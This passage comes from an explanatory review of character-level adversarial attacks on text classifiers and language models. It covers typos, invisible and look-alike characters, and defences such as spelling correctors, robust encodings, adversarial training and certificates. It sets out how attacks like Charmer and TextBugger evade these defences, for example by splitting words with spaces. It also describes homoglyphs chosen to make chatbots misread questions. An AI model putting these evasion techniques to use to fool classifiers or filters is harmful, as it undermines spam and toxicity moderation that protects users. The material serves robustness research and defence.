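Abad Rocamora and colleagues also attacked the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. They asked it whether a review was positive or negative and compared the probabilities it gave to the two answers. The attacks changed only the review, not the question. Charmer-Fast succeeded on 95.47% of the film-review sentences with an average of 2.55 edits, while DeepWordBug succeeded on 50.82% with an average of 5.24.

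Llama 2 was therefore only slightly harder to fool than BERT, despite being many times larger. This result comes from a small 2023 model and shouldn't be applied to current ones. It also depends on the attacker seeing the model's probabilities, which a chat service that returns only text doesn't provide.

### Random typos and chosen edits

Most studies of newer models add typos at random, which understates what an attacker can do. For BERT, we can estimate by how much, because researchers have tried three ways of choosing a single edit on the same film-review sentences. The last column shows the share of originally correct answers that became wrong after the edit.

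| Choice of edit | Source | Answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| A typo in a random word | *Adv-BERT* | 7% |
| A typo in the word with the largest gradient | *Adv-BERT* | 26% |
| The best edit that Charmer finds | Abad Rocamora and colleagues | 64% |

The last row isn't perfectly comparable, since Charmer can insert symbols that would not pass for typos, but the difference is still large. A developer who tested BERT with one random typo per sentence would have concluded that it was fairly robust.

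In *Adv-BERT*, random typos did more damage than targeted ones from the seventh typo onward, so the benefit of targeting lies in the first few edits. Those edits also matter most to an attacker who wants the text to look normal.

An attacker who searches for an edit that fools the model can succeed even when a random typo would almost never cause a mistake. Suppose that only one in every 1,000 single-character edits makes a model err on a given sentence. The sentence about the film has up to 4,648 possible single-character edits. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of causing an error, at least one would work 99% of the time, and an attacker with enough queries could find it.

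### How newer models handle typos

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put random typos into a tenth of the words in a question, one per word. They averaged percentage accuracy over four tests: answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, applying physical common sense, choosing how a text continues, and doing school arithmetic.

| Model | No typos | Neighboring key | Swapped letters |
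|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 69.6 | 55.0 | 53.9 |

GPT-5.4, which newer OpenAI models have since overtaken, still lost 5 to 15 points, and it lost more when it reasoned before answering. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a longer chain of reasoning spreads an early misreading instead of correcting it. But they used only 100 questions per test for the OpenAI models, and on one test GPT-5.4's score without reasoning rose by 3 points when they swapped letters. Small differences in the table may therefore be due to chance.

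Some of the lost accuracy comes from typos that change the correct answer. Zhu and colleagues describe their typos as preserving the meaning, but they also put them in numbers. If a swap turns "15 apples" into "51 apples", a model that answers the new question correctly is marked wrong. On arithmetic questions that four smaller models had solved, a swap that hit a number led to a wrong answer 77% of the time, compared with 33% when it hit only words. Many of the number swaps are not adversarial examples by the usual definition, which requires the correct answer to stay the same.

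The position of a typo mattered for words as well as numbers. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to each arithmetic problem and swapped letters either there or in the part needed for the solution. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points in the first case and 21.0 in the second. The kind and rate of typo were the same, so this is good evidence that an attacker gains a lot by choosing the place. (Some of the 21 points again come from altered numbers.)

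Zhao and colleagues avoided that problem by leaving numbers unchanged. They added keyboard-based typos in 12 languages to tests of 18 open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 families. Arithmetic scores still fell, with the Qwen3 models' average dropping from about 40 to 27 at seven typos for every ten words. But on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, a classification task, the Qwen3 models did almost as well with typos in a tenth of the words as without any. Even the mainly English-trained OLMo 2 models lost less than 10 points on this task at the highest typo rate.

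Text classification therefore seems to be one of the easier tasks when the input contains typos. A review or news item usually contains several clues to its label, whereas a number in an arithmetic problem may appear only once. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) found the same pattern in small decision models. Random typos at a rate of 20% changed 28% of one 0.8-billion-parameter model's answers on a natural language inference test, but at most 3% of its answers about medical cases, which contained redundant clues. Larger models changed fewer of their answers. Averaged over three datasets, the same typos changed 16.0% of the 0.8-billion-parameter model's answers and 6.0% of a 9-billion-parameter model's.

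Accuracy on clean text is a poor guide to robustness against typos. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on classifying user requests by intent. Qwen2-7B was the most accurate on clean text, at 71.8%, but with typos it lost nearly nine times as many points as its successor, Qwen2.5-7B. The test used 500 requests and only one set of random typos, so the exact ratio may not be reliable.

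### Invisible and look-alike characters

Some of the strongest results for newer models come from text with far more edits than any attack described so far uses. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted invisible characters after every character, including spaces. A 200-character question then differs from the original by at least 200 edits but looks identical on a screen. The model receives "the" as six tokens, three of them noise. The table shows accuracy on arithmetic problems in percent.

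| Model | No noise | 1 per character | 2 per character | 3 per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 88.5 | 80.0 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning on | 96.4 | 79.8 | 52.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning on | 95.6 | 57.5 | 7.0 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 93.6 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

DeepSeek's result is remarkable because three quarters of the characters it received were noise. Results varied widely between models, and size doesn't explain all of the variation. Llama 3.1-70B has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen3-30B but did much worse. When Zhuo and colleagues told Qwen3-30B that the text contained meaningless characters and that it should remove them, its accuracy with one inserted per original character rose from 57.5% to 72.8%.

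Breaking words into pieces does limited harm by itself, at least to larger models. Zhuo and colleagues also gave models clean text with every character as a separate token. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell only from 95.6% to 93.0%, while Qwen3-0.6B's fell from 58.9% to 24.0%.

This complicates Zhu and colleagues' explanation of their results, which is that unusual fragments draw the model's attention away from the words it needs. More fragmentation did go with more errors in their data. But when they imitated the mistakes of software that reads scanned pages, words broke into even more pieces than with swapped letters, and Llama 3.3-70B still solved 91% of the arithmetic problems, compared with 79% after swaps. They suggest that the pieces produced by scanning mistakes were more familiar to the model. Swaps may also have produced a different valid number more often.

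For some models, however, the number of extra tokens predicts the damage well. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) tested 16 kinds of character change on three models and found rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 between the growth in token count and the share of right answers lost. One model lost 72% of its right answers when an invisible space was added after every character. It lost 57% when every possible letter was replaced with a Cyrillic look-alike, but only 5.7% when a tenth of those letters were replaced.

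These results don't measure how many edits a search would need, because the changes were random or applied everywhere. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (Alexander, Juneja and colleagues, 2026), a small study, comes closer. Its goal was to alter homework questions so that students could still read them but chatbots would get them wrong. Heavy alteration failed on a well-known question about irrational numbers. ChatGPT and Gemini answered it correctly even after nearly every character had changed and people found it hard to read. The models had probably seen the question in training and could fill in the rest from memory.

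Alexander and colleagues then reworded the question to ask about the product of 7x and y instead of x and y. They showed chatbots look-alikes for the digit 7 and chose one that people could read but the chatbots didn't recognize. When they replaced the 7 with that one character, ChatGPT ignored it and wrote a proof about x times y.

One chosen character succeeded where dozens of others had failed, as expected from the results on BERT. But the mistake was mild, because the statement is true with or without the 7. ChatGPT's verdict was still correct, and its proof only needs to add that 7x is also a nonzero rational number. The attack would have failed if the task had been to label the statement true or false.

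## Do spelling correctors and robust training stop these attacks?

Spelling correctors and robust training stop many of the attacks they were designed to stop, but they usually fail against other kinds of edits. One defense kept an attack's success rate below 1% when the attacker followed five rules about which characters to change, but the attack always succeeded without those rules. Whether these defenses are adequate therefore depends on which edits count as realistic.

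### Correcting the spelling first

The simplest defense is to run a spelling corrector over the text before it reaches the classifier. Gao and colleagues tried this with a free Python program on news items that DeepWordBug had misspelled. The word-based LSTM classified 88.45% of the unaltered items correctly. The table shows its accuracy on the misspelled items, in percent.

| Edit to each chosen word | No corrector | With corrector |
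|---|---|---|
| Insert one letter | 12.28 | 82.07 |
| Swap two neighboring letters | 14.77 | 77.34 |
| Substitute one letter | 12.28 | 74.85 |
| Delete one letter | 14.06 | 62.43 |
| Substitute two letters | 11.90 | 54.54 |
| Delete two letters | 14.25 | 33.67 |

An inserted letter is the easiest edit to undo because all the original letters are still there. Deletion removes information. Without its "a", "heart" becomes "hert", which is one edit from "heart" but also from "hurt", "herd" and "hero". Without the "e" as well, it becomes "hrt", which is closer to "hurt" than to "heart", so a corrector that picks the nearest word will get it wrong. Human readers also have fewer letters to work from, so the edits that survive correction best are probably also among the hardest to read.

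This test overstates how well the corrector works, because DeepWordBug's misspellings were selected without using the corrector. An attacker could run the same free program and discard every misspelling it repairs.

Gao and colleagues also objected that the corrector was slow and could remove evidence the classifier could use. A deliberate misspelling can be a sign of spam, as it was in the Enron email, and once the corrector fixes it, the message looks normal.

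Li and colleagues tested a context-aware commercial spelling checker from Microsoft. The table shows attack success rates in percent before and after correction. The first two rows cover film reviews and the others cover toxic comments.

| Service | TextBugger before | TextBugger after | DeepWordBug before | DeepWordBug after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 100 | 20.8 | 68.1 | 9.8 |
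| Microsoft Azure | 100 | 32.2 | 56.3 | 15.9 |
| Google Perspective | 60.1 | 35.6 | 33.5 | 16.5 |
| Aylien | 68.4 | 42.7 | 53.1 | 30.4 |

The checker stopped about 40% to 80% of the TextBugger attacks that had succeeded on these services. It repaired fewer than 10% of the word substitutions, because the substitutes are spelled correctly. It corrected less than 40% of the letter swaps in the toxic comments sent to Perspective and Aylien. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker could use more of the edits that the checker misses.

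### A corrector built for attacks

Pruthi and colleagues trained a small neural network to match each misspelled word to the intended word from a list of 10,000. For each word, the network receives the first letter, the last letter and a count of each letter in between, regardless of order. "Heart" and "haert" therefore give the network the same input. It processes the whole sentence, so neighboring words can help identify the right one.

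Pruthi and colleagues tried three ways of handling a word that the network didn't recognize: passing it on unchanged, using a second network with a larger vocabulary, or replacing it with the neutral word "a". The table shows the percentage of words each version got wrong when nearly every longer word had an error, and the percentage of film-review sentences BERT then classified correctly after the most harmful edits the attacker could find.

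| Treatment of unrecognized words | Words wrong | Accuracy, one edit | Accuracy, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corrector | – | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Pass on unchanged | 10.2 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Ask the second network | 6.9 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Replace with "a" | 10.6 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

The most accurate version of the word-recognition network didn't protect BERT best. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by sensitivity, which they measured by misspelling a word in every permitted way and dividing the number of different inputs that reached the classifier by the number of misspellings. Sensitivity was 30.3% when the network passed unrecognized words on and 11.3% when it replaced them with "a". Replacing a word discards its meaning, but it leaves the attacker with one possible outcome instead of dozens.

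With the replacement rule, BERT scored 88.3% with or without swaps inside words, as expected, since the correction network ignores the order of the inner letters. In paraphrase recognition, however, the rule lowered accuracy on unaltered text from 89% to 84%, because the network replaced some correctly spelled names.

### Giving similar words the same code

*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) describes a defense that sorts 100,000 common words into groups and replaces each word with the most frequent member of its group, rather than trying to recover the intended word. It also assigns every typo to a group. If two words can turn into the same typo, putting them in one group prevents that typo from changing the replacement for either word.

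For example, inserting a letter turns "at" into "aut", and deleting one turns "aunt" into "aut". If "at" and "aunt" are in different groups, "aut" can be assigned to only one of them and will be wrong for the other word. Putting every word in a single group would make all typos harmless, but the classifier would learn nothing from the text. Jones and colleagues therefore balance resistance to typos against keeping words distinct, and they keep common words in separate groups where possible. "Heart" and "hurt", for instance, can both become "hert", but if they share a group, the classifier can no longer tell them apart.

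Grouping also makes it possible to check every permitted combination of typos. Jones and colleagues allow one edit in each word, which gives "the movie was miserable" 431,842,320 possible versions and an average film-review sentence about 10⁹⁷. But for 66% of those film-review sentences, all the versions produce the same sequence of codes, so the classifier needs to run only once. Most of the other sentences produce fewer than nine sequences.

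The table shows average percentage accuracy over six language tasks. The attack on the first three systems was a limited search, while the last figure is the true worst case over all permitted typos.

| System | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86.2 | 6.6 |
| BERT trained with random typos | 83.1 | 12.2 |
| BERT with the corrector from Pruthi and colleagues | 78.2 | 35.3 |
| BERT with robust encodings | 76.1 | 71.3 |

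This is a very strong result within the permitted typos, but the encoding lowers accuracy on clean text by ten points because it also changes correctly spelled words. In examples from the later paper on Charmer, the attack that searches for the fewest possible edits, the encoding changes "acting" to "among", "sound" to "said" and "career" to "center".

### Five rules for the attacker

Abad Rocamora and colleagues noticed that both defenses had faced only attackers who followed certain rules:

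- They edit no word more than once.
- They leave the first letter of a word alone.
- They leave the last letter alone.
- They don't touch words of fewer than four letters.
- They use only lowercase English letters, so they can't insert spaces, digits or punctuation.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran Charmer against both defenses on film-review sentences with all five rules, then with one removed at a time, then with none. The table shows Charmer's success rate in percent.

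| Rules in force | Corrector (Pruthi and colleagues) | Encodings (Jones and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 70.34 | 0.96 |
| All except the ban on repeats | 74.09 | 5.46 |
| All except the short-word rule | 74.61 | 0.96 |
| All except the last-letter rule | 93.91 | 71.72 |
| All except the first-letter rule | 98.58 | 88.93 |
| All except the lowercase-letter rule | 99.22 | 98.09 |
| None | 100 | 100 |

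Lifting the short-word rule didn't affect the encodings because Jones and colleagues had never relied on it. Their permitted typos include "wis" for "was".

A space does so much damage because both defenses first split the text at spaces. When Charmer changed "charming" to "ch rming", the corrector turned the two fragments into "cold running". The encodings turned "asto nding" (originally "astounding") into "also nothing". The worst-case guarantee of Jones and colleagues still holds, but it doesn't cover words split in two.

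The corrector could also make a harmless misspelling worse. In a sentence that called a film's acting and music "astounding", Charmer changed one letter to make "antounding", which satisfies all five rules. Most readers would recover the word from the context, but the corrector changed it to "annoying", which reverses the opinion. Without the rules, the corrector slightly reduced the average number of edits Charmer needed against BERT, from 1.47 to 1.28.

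### Do the rules describe readers or protect the defense?

Pruthi and colleagues took the rules about first and last letters from research on reading, which found that people cope best when only the inner letters change. In a small check with people, 48 of 50 sentences that had fooled the classifier kept their sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones. This supports the claim that edits within the rules are harmless, at least with only one or two per sentence. It doesn't show that edits outside the rules destroy the meaning, and students in the Durham reading experiment could still answer questions about sentences with swaps at the beginnings of words.

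Real misspellings often break the rules on first letters, last letters and lowercase letters. Zhao and colleagues' typing model favors the ends of words, and people evading filters have long broken words up with spaces, dots and symbols. When a filter faces spammers, these rules mainly help the defense.

The short-word rule is easier to justify, because it excludes edits such as "not" to "now" that can change the correct label. Keeping it makes the success rate more trustworthy and weakens the attack only slightly. With the rule applied, Charmer's success rate against the corrector fell from 74.61% to 70.34%. A fair test might keep this rule and the ban on repeats but drop the other three. Abad Rocamora and colleagues didn't report this combination, but dropping the lowercase rule alone was enough to defeat both defenses.

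They argue that the rules protect the meaning of every word, whereas an attacker only has to preserve the overall meaning and can sacrifice a word. This argument works for a long news item but is less convincing for a one-line film review in which the sacrificed word is "charming", and they didn't test whether readers could still make it out. Most people can probably read "ch rming". Another of Charmer's edits, "æharming", is also readable but would look odd in a review supposedly written by an ordinary customer.

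The corrector in these tests was a small network from 2019. A current language model would probably correct "ch rming" to "charming" easily, and would be a much better first defense. But an attacker who can query the whole system can also search for misspellings that the language model gets wrong.

### Training on altered text

Adversarial training changes the classifier instead of the text. Developers make adversarial examples, label them correctly and add them to the training data. Gao and colleagues did this with 20,000 texts generated by DeepWordBug. Accuracy on altered texts rose from about 12% to 62%, while accuracy on normal ones fell slightly. The network probably learned to make better use of the words that weren't misspelled. It can't have learned to recognize the misspellings, because every misspelled word still reached it as the unknown token.

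Li and colleagues reported a larger gain from retraining with only 2,000 altered texts, which cut TextBugger's success against an LSTM toxic-comment detector from 94.8% to 11.0%. However, they tested the retrained network on existing TextBugger texts, which may be much easier to resist than texts from a new search aimed at that network. They also warn that developers need to know the attack in advance, and that attackers seldom publish their methods.

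When Pruthi and colleagues let the attacker search again after retraining, most of the benefit disappeared. Adversarial training raised BERT's accuracy under a one-edit attack from 45.8% to 47.0%, while training on random typos lowered it to 41.0%. The retrained models handled the misspellings in their training data but not misspellings of new words.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues had more success by running Charmer throughout training, so that the model was always trained on edits chosen to fool its current version. The success rate of a one-edit attack fell from 64.02% to 20.34%, while accuracy on clean text fell from 92.43% to 87.20%. This is the most encouraging result for adversarial training against character edits, but it covers only a single edit, and a second or third would presumably raise the attack's success rate.

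The protection didn't extend to other kinds of attack. TextFooler, which replaces whole words, succeeded about 95% of the time both before and after this training. Training against a different word-replacement attack lowered TextFooler's success rate to 71.36% but left the model no safer from character edits. It also lowered accuracy on clean text to 80.94%.

### What a certificate guarantees

A failed attack doesn't prove that a classifier is safe, because a better search might succeed. A certificate guarantees, for one particular text, that no change within a stated distance will alter the classifier's answer. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) provides certificates for edit distance, covering insertions, deletions and substitutions. In its experiments the units are whole words separated by spaces, so changing "heart" to either "hexrt" or "zzzzz" is one edit.

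Their method makes thousands of copies of a text and deletes most of the words in each copy at random. The classifier labels every copy, and the most common label wins. Suppose each word has a 90% chance of deletion and the attacker misspells one word. That word is missing from 90% of the copies, so those copies are exactly what they would have been without the attack. If the attacker misspells r words, all of them are missing from a share 0.9ʳ of the copies, and only the remaining votes can change. The label is safe as long as

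p₁ − (1 − 0.9ʳ) > p₂ + (1 − 0.9ʳ)

where p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the winning label and the runner-up.

Suppose a hypothetical email gets 95% of the votes for "spam" and 5% for "legitimate". With 90% deletion, five misspelled words can affect at most 41% of the votes. Even if all of those switched to "legitimate", "spam" would still win by 54% to 46%. Six misspelled words can affect 47%, which could make "spam" lose by 48% to 52%. The certificate therefore covers five misspelled words, and even a unanimous vote would raise that only to six.

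Huang and colleagues estimate the vote shares from a sample by running the classifier about 5,000 times per text, and each certificate holds with 95% confidence. The table shows their results with RoBERTa as the classifier. The last column gives the median number of word edits the certificates cover.

| Texts | Average words | Accuracy without CERT-ED (%) | Accuracy with CERT-ED (%) | Edits covered |
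|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 38 | 94.84 | 93.33 | 2 |
| Film reviews | 231 | 93.47 | 88.26 | 2 |
| Spam | 228 | 98.02 | 97.81 | 6 |

The spam filter lost surprisingly little accuracy when it saw only about 23 words of each email at a time. The film review classifier did worse, perhaps because, as Huang and colleagues suggest, a review's sentiment can depend on a single word such as "not".

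A certificate for six edits would cover the two misspelled words in DeepWordBug's refinancing email but not the 14 in the gas email. Splitting "charming" into "ch rming" counts as two edits because it turns one word into two. This kind of edit defeated the corrector and the encodings, but the certificate still covers it if the total stays within six edits.

Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, certify robustness to single-character edits instead. They train a convolutional network to limit how much each edit can change its scores. If the permitted edits can't close the gap between the top two scores, they can't change the label. The check takes one run of the network instead of thousands, but it guarantees a correct answer for only 38.80% of AG's News items after one edit and 13.93% after two. Some of the other items may also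 withstand these edits, but the method can't prove it.

Other successors try to improve the deletion method. *CERT-ED* uses the same deletion rate for every text in a dataset, so deleting 90% of the words leaves 23 words of a long email but only about four of a news item. *AdaptDel* (2025) varies the rate from text to text. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) offers a substitute for the full certificate that needs less computation, but its guarantee holds only on average over many texts.

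All these certificates rely on edit distance, which is a weakness because a small edit can change the correct answer. If a classifier labels "this film is not good" as negative and is certified against any one-word edit to that sentence, it must also label "this film is good" as negative.
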